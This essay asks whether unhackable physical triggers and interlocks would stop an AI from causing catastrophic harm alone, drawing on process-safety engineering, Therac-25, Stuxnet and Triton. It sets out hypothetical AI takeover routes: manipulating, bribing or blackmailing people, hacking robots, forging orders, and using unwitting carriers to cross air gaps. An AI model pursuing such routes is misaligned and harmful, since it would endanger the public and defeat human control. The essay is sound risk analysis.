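# Can Physical Triggers That Cannot Be Hacked Stop an AI From Causing Harm Alone?

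## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that outputs data, such as text, images, code, and commands to other programs. Many dangerous actions require more than data. They also need a physical trigger, which is a part that someone or something must physically move before the action can happen. For example, missile crews turn keys before a launch, plant operators open some valves by hand, and a grenade does not go off until somebody pulls the pin. Some people doubt that an AI could cause a catastrophe because of such triggers. They argue that software cannot move these parts by itself and that a purely mechanical part cannot be hacked.

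The dispute is about whether an AI would have the means to cause harm alone. Whether it would ever aim at harm is a separate question with a large literature, and the answer does not affect what a closed valve can hold back.

### The argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Some catastrophic acts cannot happen until a physical part moves.
2. Software cannot move that part.
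3. Nobody can alter the part remotely.
4. Therefore an AI cannot carry out those acts alone.

This argument is narrower than what people tend to say in conversation. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post written to help people answer the objection, gives the usual version, that a strong AI without robot bodies has very limited options for affecting the real world and so cannot threaten humanity from the internet. That version is easy to attack, because a program that can send emails and move money already affects the real world a great deal. The numbered version covers only particular acts and identifies the part that guards each one, so a defender can give up the general claim and still keep this one.

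Nuclear weapons are the favourite example. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) write: "These weapons are not networked. They cannot be directly hacked." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They argue mostly from the age of the technology. The first bombs contained no computing equipment, and a nuclear explosion needs only conventional explosives that drive fissile material together hard enough. Missiles do use microprocessors for guidance, but they could run on technology known in the 1950s.

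Goldstein and Salib were asking a slightly different question, though. They wanted to know whether one country's AI could disable another country's arsenal and so end nuclear deterrence, which is why they also discuss how hard it is to find a submarine. Keeping weapons off networks helps against both sabotage and unauthorised launch, while hiding them helps only against sabotage. The word "directly" also limits their claim, since they allow that an AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

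Similar confidence has come from inside the US Air Force. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," Lt. Col. Jason Rossi said of the computer system that receives orders for American nuclear forces, as The Washington Times (2019) reported when the Air Force retired the system's 8-inch floppy disks. (An IP address is the number that identifies a device on the internet.)

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, turns the argument into advice: "don't give computers the capability to launch devastating weapons". It calls this an easy way to avoid a self-inflicted doomsday. But if governments can give computers a launch capability, then "software cannot move that part" is true only as long as nobody fits a motor to it. EFF also asks for safeguards to keep generative AI from faking the orders that people with launch authority would obey.

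*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns about AI agents that attack through computer networks, but it accepts part of this argument, namely that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm from strategic weapons.

Two similar arguments are easy to confuse with this one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand the launch decision to a machine. That is a claim about politicians, and its strength would not change if a launch took only a mouse click. The second argument, one of several sceptical arguments catalogued in *Why They Disagree* (2025), is that building a biological weapon takes real-world expertise that an AI cannot supply. The obstacle in that case is the need for practical skill, and there is no single part that an engineer could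 inspect or lock.

### The reply: someone else can turn the key

The best-known replies argue that something other than the AI can turn the key. They consist largely of lists of possible intermediaries, meaning people or machines that carry out the physical step between an AI's output and a physical effect. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023, gave the shortest version at a conference that May. If AI models cannot pull levers directly, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Brown reports the remark in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

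In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. They could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He explicitly defers the question of why they would attack. He asks the reader to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would worry about them, and so should worry about AIs in the same position. The size of the population matters to his argument. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

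In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs win by acquiring property, servers, factories and weapons of their own, after which the existing launch keys no longer matter much. This doesn't show that any particular key is easy to bypass. His reply is therefore more relevant to whether physical triggers can save civilisation than to whether a given trigger works.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers the same objection. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, write that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or simply by asking, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They add that an AI could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners, and that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory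 might be all it needed. Their evidence that language models can already get groups of people to act is fairly light: an AI-planned storytelling event and a nonexistent Halloween parade that drew hundreds of people. Attending a parade is free and alarms nobody, so persuading people to do it is much easier than persuading staff in a guarded control room who have trained to refuse odd requests.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers the lack of a physical body the best counterargument to the fear that powerful AIs could take over the world. He rejects it in two sentences, arguing that AIs could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars or speed up the building of new robots, and that people already do plenty of things on behalf of someone they have never met.

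Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the most careful version of the reply in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. In a short section headed "AI Has No Body", they treat a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite two experiments from 2023, ReAct and Toolformer, in which language models learned to take actions in test environments and to call on other programs, but they say these results do not establish that an AI could reliably operate critical infrastructure. In their account, the physical consequences an AI can have depend on which actions its interfaces permit and how people have constrained those actions. A physical trigger is one such constraint, so their analysis allows that it could work. It only rules out concluding that an AI is harmless because it has no body.

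In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith wrote that a large language model (an LLM, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can tell a human to do things, but "there's really no way it can 'tell' a robot to do things". He took back much of this in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), where he says he had missed that computer code is just another language. Machines obey code, so his remark about robots no longer holds. Smith still expects AI to need people as its physical agents for years, and he now worries most about automated biology laboratories.

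One point from Smith's 2023 post still holds, even though he has since changed his mind. He argued that if someone would release a biological weapon for money, a human zealot or despot will sooner or later pay them to do it. People who could be bribed this way were already a risk before AI. He concluded that people should make the systems around dangerous weapons robust against human error and madness, which is good advice whether the bribe comes from a despot or an AI.

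### What "alone" means

Much of the disagreement comes down to one word in the conclusion. An AI acts alone in the strict sense if no person performs any step of the action. It acts alone in the wide sense if people may perform steps, but none of them knowingly helps to cause the harm. (In neither sense does it count that people built the computer or keep the power on. Otherwise nothing would ever act alone.)

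Suppose an AI orders a dangerous parcel, and a courier who doesn't know what is inside delivers it to the victim's door. In the strict sense, the AI did not act alone, because it needed a person to make the delivery. In the wide sense it did, because nobody else had any part in the plan. Anyone who said that the AI could not do this without a person was right in the strict sense, but the need for a courier did not protect the victim.

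Criminal law has long dealt with people who use others in this way, under the doctrine of innocent agency. One question in *Pinkstone v The Queen*, in the High Court of Australia, was whether an air courier's acts counted as those of the person who had sent a prohibited drug from Sydney to Perth. According to Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, the doctrine makes the instigator the perpetrator rather than an accessory to what the innocent person did. The Supreme Court of Virginia applied it in *McAlevy v. Commonwealth*, in which a man sold farm equipment he did not own and left the unsuspecting buyer to haul it away. The court held that someone who commits a crime through an "innocent or unwitting agent" is a principal, just as if he had carried off the goods himself. These rules are about people and do not settle the legal position of an AI, but they show that the wide sense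 is an ordinary way to think about who did something, rather than a trick of definition by people who worry about AI.

An officer who obeys a forged launch order helps unknowingly because he does not know the order is false, even though he knows what a missile does. A blackmailed engineer who understands what will follow when she opens the valve helps knowingly, though unwillingly. Whether a bribed person helps knowingly depends on what they have been led to believe.

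The replies to the argument vary in strength once the two senses of "alone" are separated. A robot that an AI commands directly involves no person, so wherever such a machine can reach the trigger, the argument fails even in the strict sense. Tricking a person defeats it only in the wide sense. The crime boss in prison does not defeat it in either sense, because his lieutenants know what they are doing. *Memetic Judo #2* makes a similar comparison, that if an AI could not change the world without a body, then neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade a country on his own. But the dictator's soldiers also know that they are invading. These comparisons show that someone can cause enormous harm without touching anything, but not that he can do it alone. A defender of the argument can fairly point this out, though it offers little reassurance.

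### Parts that stop things and parts that send messages

The argument's other weak point is the premise that nobody can alter the part remotely. On an old gas cooker, turning the tap moves a piece of metal out of the way of the gas. The tap is a physical block, meaning a part in the path of the energy or material itself, so no message can get round it. The start button in a modern car is also a physical trigger, but pressing it only sends a signal to a computer, which starts the motor. The button is a physical input, meaning a part whose movement only produces a message that other equipment obeys. A program that can put the same message on the same wire can start the motor without anyone pressing the button.

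The argument needs the premise that no message can produce the effect the physical part is there to prevent. Nobody can reshape a car's start button over the internet, but that protects nothing if the computer behind the button accepts the start command from another source. A physical block satisfies the premise by definition, but somebody has to check the wiring to know whether a physical input does. A part can also look like a physical block without being one. A motorized valve sits in the pipe, but it opens when the plant's industrial control system (the computers that operate pumps, valves, breakers and other plant equipment) sends the command.

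An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless a set condition holds. The glossary entry *interlock device*, from the equipment maker Omron, follows the international standard ISO 14119 and gives the example of a machine that will not run until someone closes its guard. Such a device can be mechanical or electrical. AIChE's *Interlock*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines the term more broadly, to include both automatic responses to a process that has gone out of limits and two parts that lock together only by physically blocking each other. Since an interlock may be a few lines of code or just pieces of metal, you learn very little about whether software could switch it off from hearing that a plant "has an interlock".

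An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. Unlike a pin or a valve, it keeps messages from arriving but does nothing about those that get in. Engineers argue over the exact wording of the definition. The standard one, which Josefowitz (2022) discussed with colleagues in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them only manually, under human control. One colleague proposed also ruling out wireless connections. Rossi's remark about the missing IP address is a similar but weaker claim. It means only that the launch-message system was not on the internet, though its purpose was still to receive messages.

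Data can still cross an air gap. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that people copy files to a USB drive or similar device and carry them to the isolated machine. Whoever carries the drive is an intermediary, and may know as little about its contents as the courier knows about the parcel's.

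## How a physical interlock stops a software command

If a harmful command reaches a plant's computers, over a network or on a USB drive, the damage it can do depends on what lies between those computers and the steam, gas or chemicals they control. A launch key or a grenade pin prevents an action until someone moves it, while many industrial safety devices stay still, sometimes for years, and then move by themselves when a pressure, speed or temperature gets too high.

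### Springs, weights and wires

The most familiar of these devices is the pressure relief valve, which American law requires on virtually all pressure vessels. *Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, by the process-safety engineering firm Kenexis, explains how it works. The valve's inlet opens directly onto the vessel, and a spring holds the valve shut. The contents push against the valve with a force equal to their pressure times the area they push on. When that force exceeds the spring's, the valve opens and the contents escape to a containment or disposal system before the vessel bursts. An attacker would have to tighten the spring or block the pipe to keep the valve shut, which a software command cannot do.

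A plant could do the same job with a pressure sensor, a computer and a motorized vent. This would normally work just as well, but a malicious program could change the pressure reading or withhold the command to open, and the vent would stay closed while the pressure climbed.

A mechanical overspeed trip protects turbines and other fast-rotating machines. A spring attaches a small weight to the shaft. As the shaft turns faster, the weight pulls outward, and past a certain speed it swings far enough to strike an arm linked to the steam valve. The valve closes and the turbine slows down. According to Kenexis, designers have only recently started using programmable controllers for this job, which exposes the machine to attack in a way that the spring and weight did not.

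Electrical devices can be just as independent, provided no computer sits in the circuit. Suppose a fuel valve stays open only while current flows through a coil. A hardwired cut-out is a relay in that circuit which breaks the current when a sensor gets too hot, and a spring then closes the valve. The sensor does send a signal to the relay, so this looks a bit like a physical input. The difference is that the relay interrupts the power itself. If the computer has its own switch on the same line, either switch can cut the current, but neither can restore it while the other is open. The computer can therefore close the valve whenever it likes, but cannot hold it open against the relay. (Nuclear weapons contain a related part, the strong link, in the path of the firing energy.)

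Some emergency stop buttons cut the motor's power supply, while others, like the start button in a modern car, only send a message to a controller. Both kinds are red, and an operator could not tell them apart by looking.

### The hackability test

Process-safety engineers can systematically check which safeguards would survive an attack on a plant's computers. Edward Marszal, the head of Kenexis, explains the method step by step in *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*. It starts from the process hazard analysis that American regulators already require hazardous plants to carry out, in which a team of engineers and operators lists the possible accidents and the cause, consequences and safeguards for each.

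The ordinary analysis deals with equipment that fails by accident. The test assumes instead that someone hostile has taken over the industrial control system, and asks two questions about each scenario:

1. Could that person produce the cause?
2. Could that person defeat every one of the safeguards?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the scenario is "hackable". Otherwise, the analyst moves on to the next scenario.

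The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) published the same test in April of that year. The idea has since entered standard practice. IEC 61511, the international standard for plant safety systems, now requires a security risk assessment, and ISA has a procedure for doing one by looking for scenarios in which the cause and all the barriers are hackable.

For example, a pressure vessel that receives gas through a computer-controlled valve could burst if too much gas comes in. Three safeguards protect against this: an alarm, an automatic trip and a relief valve.

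| Part | What it normally does | What happens when an attacker controls the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve (the cause) | Lets in enough gas to keep the pressure steady | It opens fully and stays open |
| Alarm | Alerts an operator, who shuts off the gas | The screen shows a normal pressure and no alarm sounds |
| Automatic trip | Closes a shutoff valve when the pressure passes a limit | The safety controller never sends the command |
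| Relief valve | Opens when the pressure overcomes its spring | It opens as usual |

The alarm fails the test even though a person responds to it, because the operator knows only what the screen shows. Marszal points out that an attacker could disable the alarm and freeze the display at its last good reading. The trip fails too, because it usually runs on a separate safety controller, which is also a programmable computer. Attackers reached one at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, according to Chemical Processing's *Why Cybersecurity Belongs in Every Process Hazard Analysis*. Only the relief valve passes, but one passing safeguard is enough for the analyst to mark the scenario as not hackable.

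AIChE's *LOPC Survey* describes a similar overpressure accident, and one of its safeguards is a vent that automatically releases excess pressure to a flare. The vent would pass if a spring opens it but not if a computer does, and the description doesn't specify which.

Passing the test does not mean that a part never fails. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, describe a common method called layers of protection analysis. It multiplies the expected frequency of the cause by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. To take some made-up round numbers, say the inlet valve sticks open once in 10 years, the alarm fails 1 time in 10, the trip 1 time in 100 and the relief valve 1 time in 100. Then the expected frequency of a burst vessel is

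0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years.

Wright and colleagues advise giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach, because its reliability record comes from periods when nobody was attacking it. In the example, the attacker opens the inlet valve at will and disables both the alarm and the trip. Only the relief valve remains, which leaves a 1 in 100 chance of a burst per attack. That is far better than a certain burst, but far worse than the figure in the plant's paperwork. It cannot be converted back into a yearly figure, because attacks do not occur at a steady rate as failures from wear do.

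Spring-loaded devices cannot prevent every accident. Marszal gives the example of a reactor that uses hydrogen to remove impurities from a chemical. The reaction produces heat, so the plant injects cool hydrogen between the layers of catalyst to keep the temperature down. If an attacker shuts off the cool hydrogen, the next layer heats up, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. Eventually the vessel and its pipes melt open. The plant has two alarms and an automatic trip, but all three run on computers. A relief valve would not help, because heat rather than pressure destroys the vessel. A tougher vessel would not help either, because the reaction has no upper limit on its temperature.

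The plant can then either defend its computers better or add a safeguard that does not need them. For Marszal, the choice depends on how bad the accident would be. The industry's security standard has four levels, from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest). If the likely result is a fire that could kill one person, the plant in his example needs level 2, which its usual security measures can achieve. If the likely result is a toxic cloud that could kill several people outside the plant's fence, it needs level 4, which most plants could reach only through difficult and expensive changes.

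In the second case he recommends an analog copy of the trip. A second temperature sensor feeds a transmitter, which converts the temperature into an electric current of between 4 and 20 milliamps. A relay monitors the current and, at the danger point, cuts the power to a shutoff valve, which then closes. The analog copy would still work even if an attacker froze the digital trip. The engineer has to choose the parts carefully, because many modern transmitters of this kind contain a microprocessor.

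Marszal writes that one or another of a short list of devices (relief valves, overspeed trips, one-way valves and certain electrical monitors) can protect a plant against virtually any conceivable cyberattack. Some caution about this claim seems fair, because his company works in this field and his own reactor needed a purpose-built circuit.

The more important qualification is that the test assumes an attacker who controls only the computers. A worker who turns a hand valve counts as unhackable, or "not hackable yet", as Marszal puts it in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*. The test does not consider a forged work order that tells the worker to turn the valve. It is a good test of what an AI could do alone in the strict sense, through the control system, but it does not cover the wider sense of "alone".

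### Two radiation machines with the same fault

The Therac-25 accidents are good evidence that physical interlocks make a difference, even when there is no attacker. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) established from lawsuits and government records that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

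The Therac-25 could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. *Turntable Positioning* explains that X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, because the equipment that produces and evens out the X-rays absorbs so much of it. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, far too much radiation reached the patient. Older machines used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, three small switches sensed the turntable's position and sent it to the computer as a three-bit signal, and software decided whether treatment could start.

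At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and carried on within a few seconds. According to Leveson and Turner, one routine had already read the X-ray setting and moved on to the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds to set. It did not check the setting again. A different routine read the corrected letter and positioned the turntable for electrons, and nothing in the software compared the two settings.

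The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The prescription was for 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. A second patient at Tyler suffered the same accident in April and died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. (Not all six overdoses came from this fault. The last one, in Yakima, Washington, involved a different software error.)

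AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, shared some of this software. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started to use it, sometimes three times a week and then not again for months. After the accidents in Tyler, Texas, he experimented and found that the students were making unusual edits at the console, some of which set off the same bug that had killed two people there. But the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's scanning and would not let the beam turn on, so the bug only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

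Engineers built the Therac-20 around a machine that already worked without a computer, and they kept its interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, as Leveson and Turner report, assigned, without justification, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy". After one of the early accidents, the company told users that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. The design changes after the 1987 recall included hardware safeguards against software errors.

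According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL also changed its risk analysis to assume that software could not be relied on to contain a problem that software had started. The hackability test applies much the same rule to attackers.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had the same bug, but only the Therac-20 had independent protection, so comparing them comes closer to a controlled experiment than most accidents allow. The machines differed in other respects, and the comparison covers only one fault, so it doesn't show how the Therac-20 would have handled others. Even so, it is hard to think of an explanation for the Therac-20's blown fuses other than that its independent protection worked.

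The comparison is less informative about a deliberate adversary, because a bug's location is unrelated to where the protection is. An attacker would discover that this route blew a fuse and would look for another hazard that the circuits did not monitor. Nobody knows how many of those the Therac-20 had. The Chicago machine had also been tripping ever since the centre acquired it, and nobody had traced the cause, so an attacker probing it for weaknesses could easily have been mistaken for a careless student. However, the circuits did not depend on detecting the bug to keep the beam off, and they would also have blocked a malicious command with the same effect.

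Modern equipment may offer less of this protection. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) found that software often replaces hardware interlocks in aircraft, medical devices, nuclear plants and weapons systems. Where hardware backups remain, she writes, software often controls them.

### Cyber-Informed Engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wants engineers to go back to designing in this kind of protection. In its approach, called Cyber-Informed Engineering, design teams identify at the earliest stage the worst thing someone could do through the computers, then change the design to prevent it or limit the damage. This supplements ordinary cybersecurity, which tries to keep attackers out.

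Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, rank the options in an order borrowed from workplace safety. The best is to remove the dangerous digital function, though they admit that this is rarely possible. The next best is to substitute something less dangerous, and after that to add an "engineered control" such as a manual override. Written procedures, which are cheap but less effective, rank lower. Wright and Sachs require that the override not depend on a digital mechanism too, which would rule out the red button that sends a message to the controller.

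*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of engineered control for automated plants. A physical mechanism can replace the digital one, work alongside it, or enforce an outer limit on what it does. Marszal's analog trip works alongside a digital one, while a relief valve enforces a limit. The paper also discusses the electronic drives that set a pump's speed. Many newer drives take their settings from a software tool, which a dishonest maintenance contractor could use to change them. An engineer could instead choose a drive with small physical switches on the unit and control who gets near it, though Lampe and Gold concede that this isn't foolproof.

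In September 2025 Idaho National Laboratory published *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a guide to a database of engineering controls, and in January 2026 it released the data as the *Engineering Controls Database*. Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* lists six families of these controls: those that remove the route for an attack, help people notice an attack, limit the loss of performance, steer the system back towards safety, speed up recovery, or adapt the system afterwards. Engineers judge all of them by whether the plant stays safe and keeps working, rather than by whether its data stays secret.

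Some of the controls in the database are software, because Idaho National Laboratory includes those that act at the "algorithmic" level as well as the physical one, so anyone looking for physical blocks will have to sort through it. Lampe and Gold give the example of control logic that can tolerate false inputs, which they acknowledge is still vulnerable if someone tampers with the logic itself, for instance through the supply chain. The terminology is still settling, and the definition of engineering controls was one of the six themes of *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026), a talk given in May at the US standards agency NIST. All of this is design guidance, which gives good reasons to expect that the controls would work but is not a record of attacks they have stopped.

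### What a mechanical part leaves open

A mechanical part guards only against the hazard it was built for. Lampe and Gold see this as the main difficulty with engineered controls in general, which are often designed for one situation and so do not scale well. For example, a relief valve protects only the vessel it is bolted to, while the same firewall software can protect a thousand computers.

Even there, the engineers had to decide how much gas the valve must be able to release, based on the accidents they considered credible. Wright and colleagues note that hazard analyses often discard scenarios that need several independent failures at once, because they are so unlikely. An attacker could cause such failures deliberately, for example by opening three inlet valves together to overwhelm a relief valve sized for one. An interlock can also act too late. In the Tyler accidents, an interlock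 shut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds, but by then the patients had received their overdoses.

Mechanical parts also need maintenance. Springs corrode and valves stick. A relief valve may go years without opening, so a stuck one looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it. Wright and colleagues found that hazard analysis concentrates on the design stage and offers little guidance for later operation. None of the six methods they reviewed dealt with the supply chain, where a faulty or tampered part could enter the plant. Although the valve has no electronics, an intruder could mark an overdue test as done if the inspection schedule is kept on a computer.

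These parts respond only to a physical quantity. An overspeed trip allows every speed below its limit, whatever the turbine is being used for. The Therac-20's circuits kept the beam off when the scanning was wrong, but they would not have stopped a program from using a different patient's prescription if the scanning was in order. If a plant's computers switched to making a poison, the relief valve would stay shut as long as the pressure stayed normal.

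## How isolated and interlocked systems have been breached

An air gap is meant to keep harmful commands from reaching a plant's computers, so that the relief valve never has to open. It stops many attacks, because a remote attacker cannot log in to an isolated controller or try one attack after another until something works. Even an attacker who gets a program inside cannot watch what it does or send it new instructions, so the program has to contain the whole plan from the start.

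### What crosses an air gap

Isolated plants still need maintenance. Industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers write programs for them on a separate computer. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that this is normally a Windows machine, often a laptop, and that many controllers accept changes only from a computer plugged directly into them. The laptop may have been connected to the internet the day before. USB drives also carry software updates into the plant and backups out.

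An air gap also doesn't protect against equipment that was tampered with before delivery. Langner notes that saboteurs had supplied Iran's nuclear programme with tampered mechanical and electrical parts before anyone attacked it with software.

*Restoring Trust*, a book chapter from Idaho National Laboratory, goes further and calls air gaps a myth. Some of its examples, such as USB drives, do cross a real gap. Others are connections that mean there was never a gap: wireless links, remote access for a supplier's technicians, or a firewall between the office and the plant. The difference matters here because a USB drive needs somebody to carry it, unlike a forgotten modem. According to the chapter, a new manager may also reconnect what the last one isolated, but an attempted air gap is still worthwhile if it leaves fewer ways in.

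Temporary connections are easy to miss. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) counted American controllers of one brand that were reachable from the internet, and found 1,512 at a single point in time but 2,810 over a month. After ruling out that the same devices were reappearing at new addresses, Cheek concluded that about half of them are connected only intermittently. An operator who checks while the link is down will find nothing. Cheek also thinks, with moderate confidence, that contractors installed many of these devices and that the operators' inventories omit them. Some operators who believe they have an air gap are therefore probably wrong.

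A one-way data link, or data diode, is a stronger form of separation than a firewall. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end, a light detector at the office end, and nothing to carry a signal back. Head office can see the plant's temperatures and pressures but cannot send a command over the link, and no software change can reverse its direction. One of the usual reasons for connecting a plant to the office network is to give managers these figures, which the diode does without a two-way connection.

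Isolated systems still need a way to receive updates. Langner considers firewalls, data diodes and air gaps good but insufficient, because a contractor can walk past them to the control cabinet and plug in a laptop.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program reportedly made by the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant separated out the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs by spinning uranium gas very fast in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors break easily.

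Langner found two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one, which existed by 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the operators' screens replayed recordings of normal readings. The later one, from 2009, ran the rotors about a third too fast for fifteen minutes and, a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again.

Estimates of the damage from Stuxnet are uncertain. Buntz (2018) says in *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* that it destroyed about a fifth of the centrifuges. Langner says no information is available on how many controllers it infected, and estimates that it delayed Iran's programme by about two years. He thinks the attackers deliberately kept the damage small so that it would look like poor engineering. In summer 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every running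 machine at once would not have delayed the programme for much longer.

In Langner's account, contractors who had legitimate access to Natanz but weaker security than the plant unknowingly carried Stuxnet past the guards on infected laptops and USB sticks. Other evidence fits this. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it* (2014) reports that Liam O'Murchu, a researcher at the security company Symantec, concluded from Stuxnet's log of the computers it had infected that every infection started outside the plant. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* identifies the first victims as five Iranian companies that supplied industrial control systems, although the researchers it cites doubt that USB sticks spread the infection to them.

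Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* gives a different account. It summarises a Yahoo News report that Dutch intelligence recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic and installed Stuxnet himself. Both accounts could be true, of different versions of the program. Langner found that the early version could not spread by itself, so somebody had to bring it to the right computer. The later version copied itself from machine to machine, which suggests to him that the attackers had lost their direct access.

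If an AI had been behind the attack, whether it had acted alone would depend on which of these accounts is true. The engineer presumably knew he was helping with sabotage, but the contractors did not, so an AI that relied on them would have acted alone in the wide sense. Langner writes that the industry had worried about malicious insiders for years but had completely overlooked people who help by accident, whom he considers much more important.

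### Whether hardwired sensors would have helped

At Natanz, each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and fast-acting valves that could cut it off from the others if it started to shake. But the system that ran this protection depended on the controllers that the earlier version of Stuxnet took over. Langner thinks the attackers probably used the vibration readings to judge when to stop.

Buntz asked Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, whether hardwired vibration sensors with no software could have at least partly thwarted Stuxnet. "Your intuition is right on," Bochman replied. A hardwired cut-out triggered by vibration would not have depended on the controllers, so Stuxnet could not have disabled it.

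Vibration protection seems to be only a partial defence, because a rotor vibrates badly once something is already wrong with it. The later version of Stuxnet left the plant's vibration protection switched on, which could isolate a centrifuge with a cracked rotor but could not save the rotor. Langner also believes that the pressure attack aimed to wear rotors out early rather than break them immediately, and the resulting vibration might have stayed below the alarm level. A hardwired limit on speed or pressure would have addressed the cause more directly.

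Communications of the ACM describes a mechanical version of the idea from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The researchers deliberately crack a bearing so that it breaks at a chosen speed or level of vibration, before the machine suffers expensive damage. Malware cannot repair the crack. However, the machine shuts down only when the researchers' "detection algorithms" identify the broken bearing, and those algorithms would have to run somewhere the malware could not reach.

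### Triton and the key switch

The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, did have a physical safeguard against reprogramming. Each had a key switch on the front. Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* explains the settings. With the key at Run, the controller carries out its existing program and normally rejects changes. At Program, an engineer's computer can load a new one. At Remote, other computers can change the values that the program works with but not the program itself. (On another manufacturer's controllers, Remote allows changes to the program as well, so an engineer who moves between plants cannot rely on the label.)

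In 2017 intruders used a malicious program, later named Triton, to replace code in at least six of these controllers at Petro Rabigh. The site was not air-gapped. According to E&E News, the intruders came in through a badly configured firewall and moved from the office computers to the safety system. They could overwrite only the controllers whose key was set to Program. Dragos says the attack would have failed if the key had been set to Run.

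The podcaster Jack Rhysider, who interviewed two of the investigators, says the keys were left in the wrong position because turning them was inconvenient. The controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room. To make a change, an engineer had to walk out and turn the key, walk back to make the change, and then walk out again to turn the key back. The plant's computers raised alerts about keys in the wrong position, but operators cleared the alerts once a day and otherwise ignored them.

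Triton achieved less than its makers probably wanted. In June, one controller shut down part of the plant. Its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined it and found nothing very unusual. A larger shutdown followed on 4 August. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that a check of the controllers' code failed and the safety system began a safe shutdown. The plant stayed down for more than a week, but there was no explosion or gas leak.

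E&E News reports that the intruders probably did not mean to cause the shutdown, and that their final aim is still unknown. If they had disabled the safety system and then caused a dangerous fault, the plant would not have shut down automatically. The investigators worried about explosions and poisonous hydrogen sulphide. The controllers shut down when something is wrong, which protected the plant because the intruders' program contained a mistake, but nobody knows whether this would have stopped a program without one.

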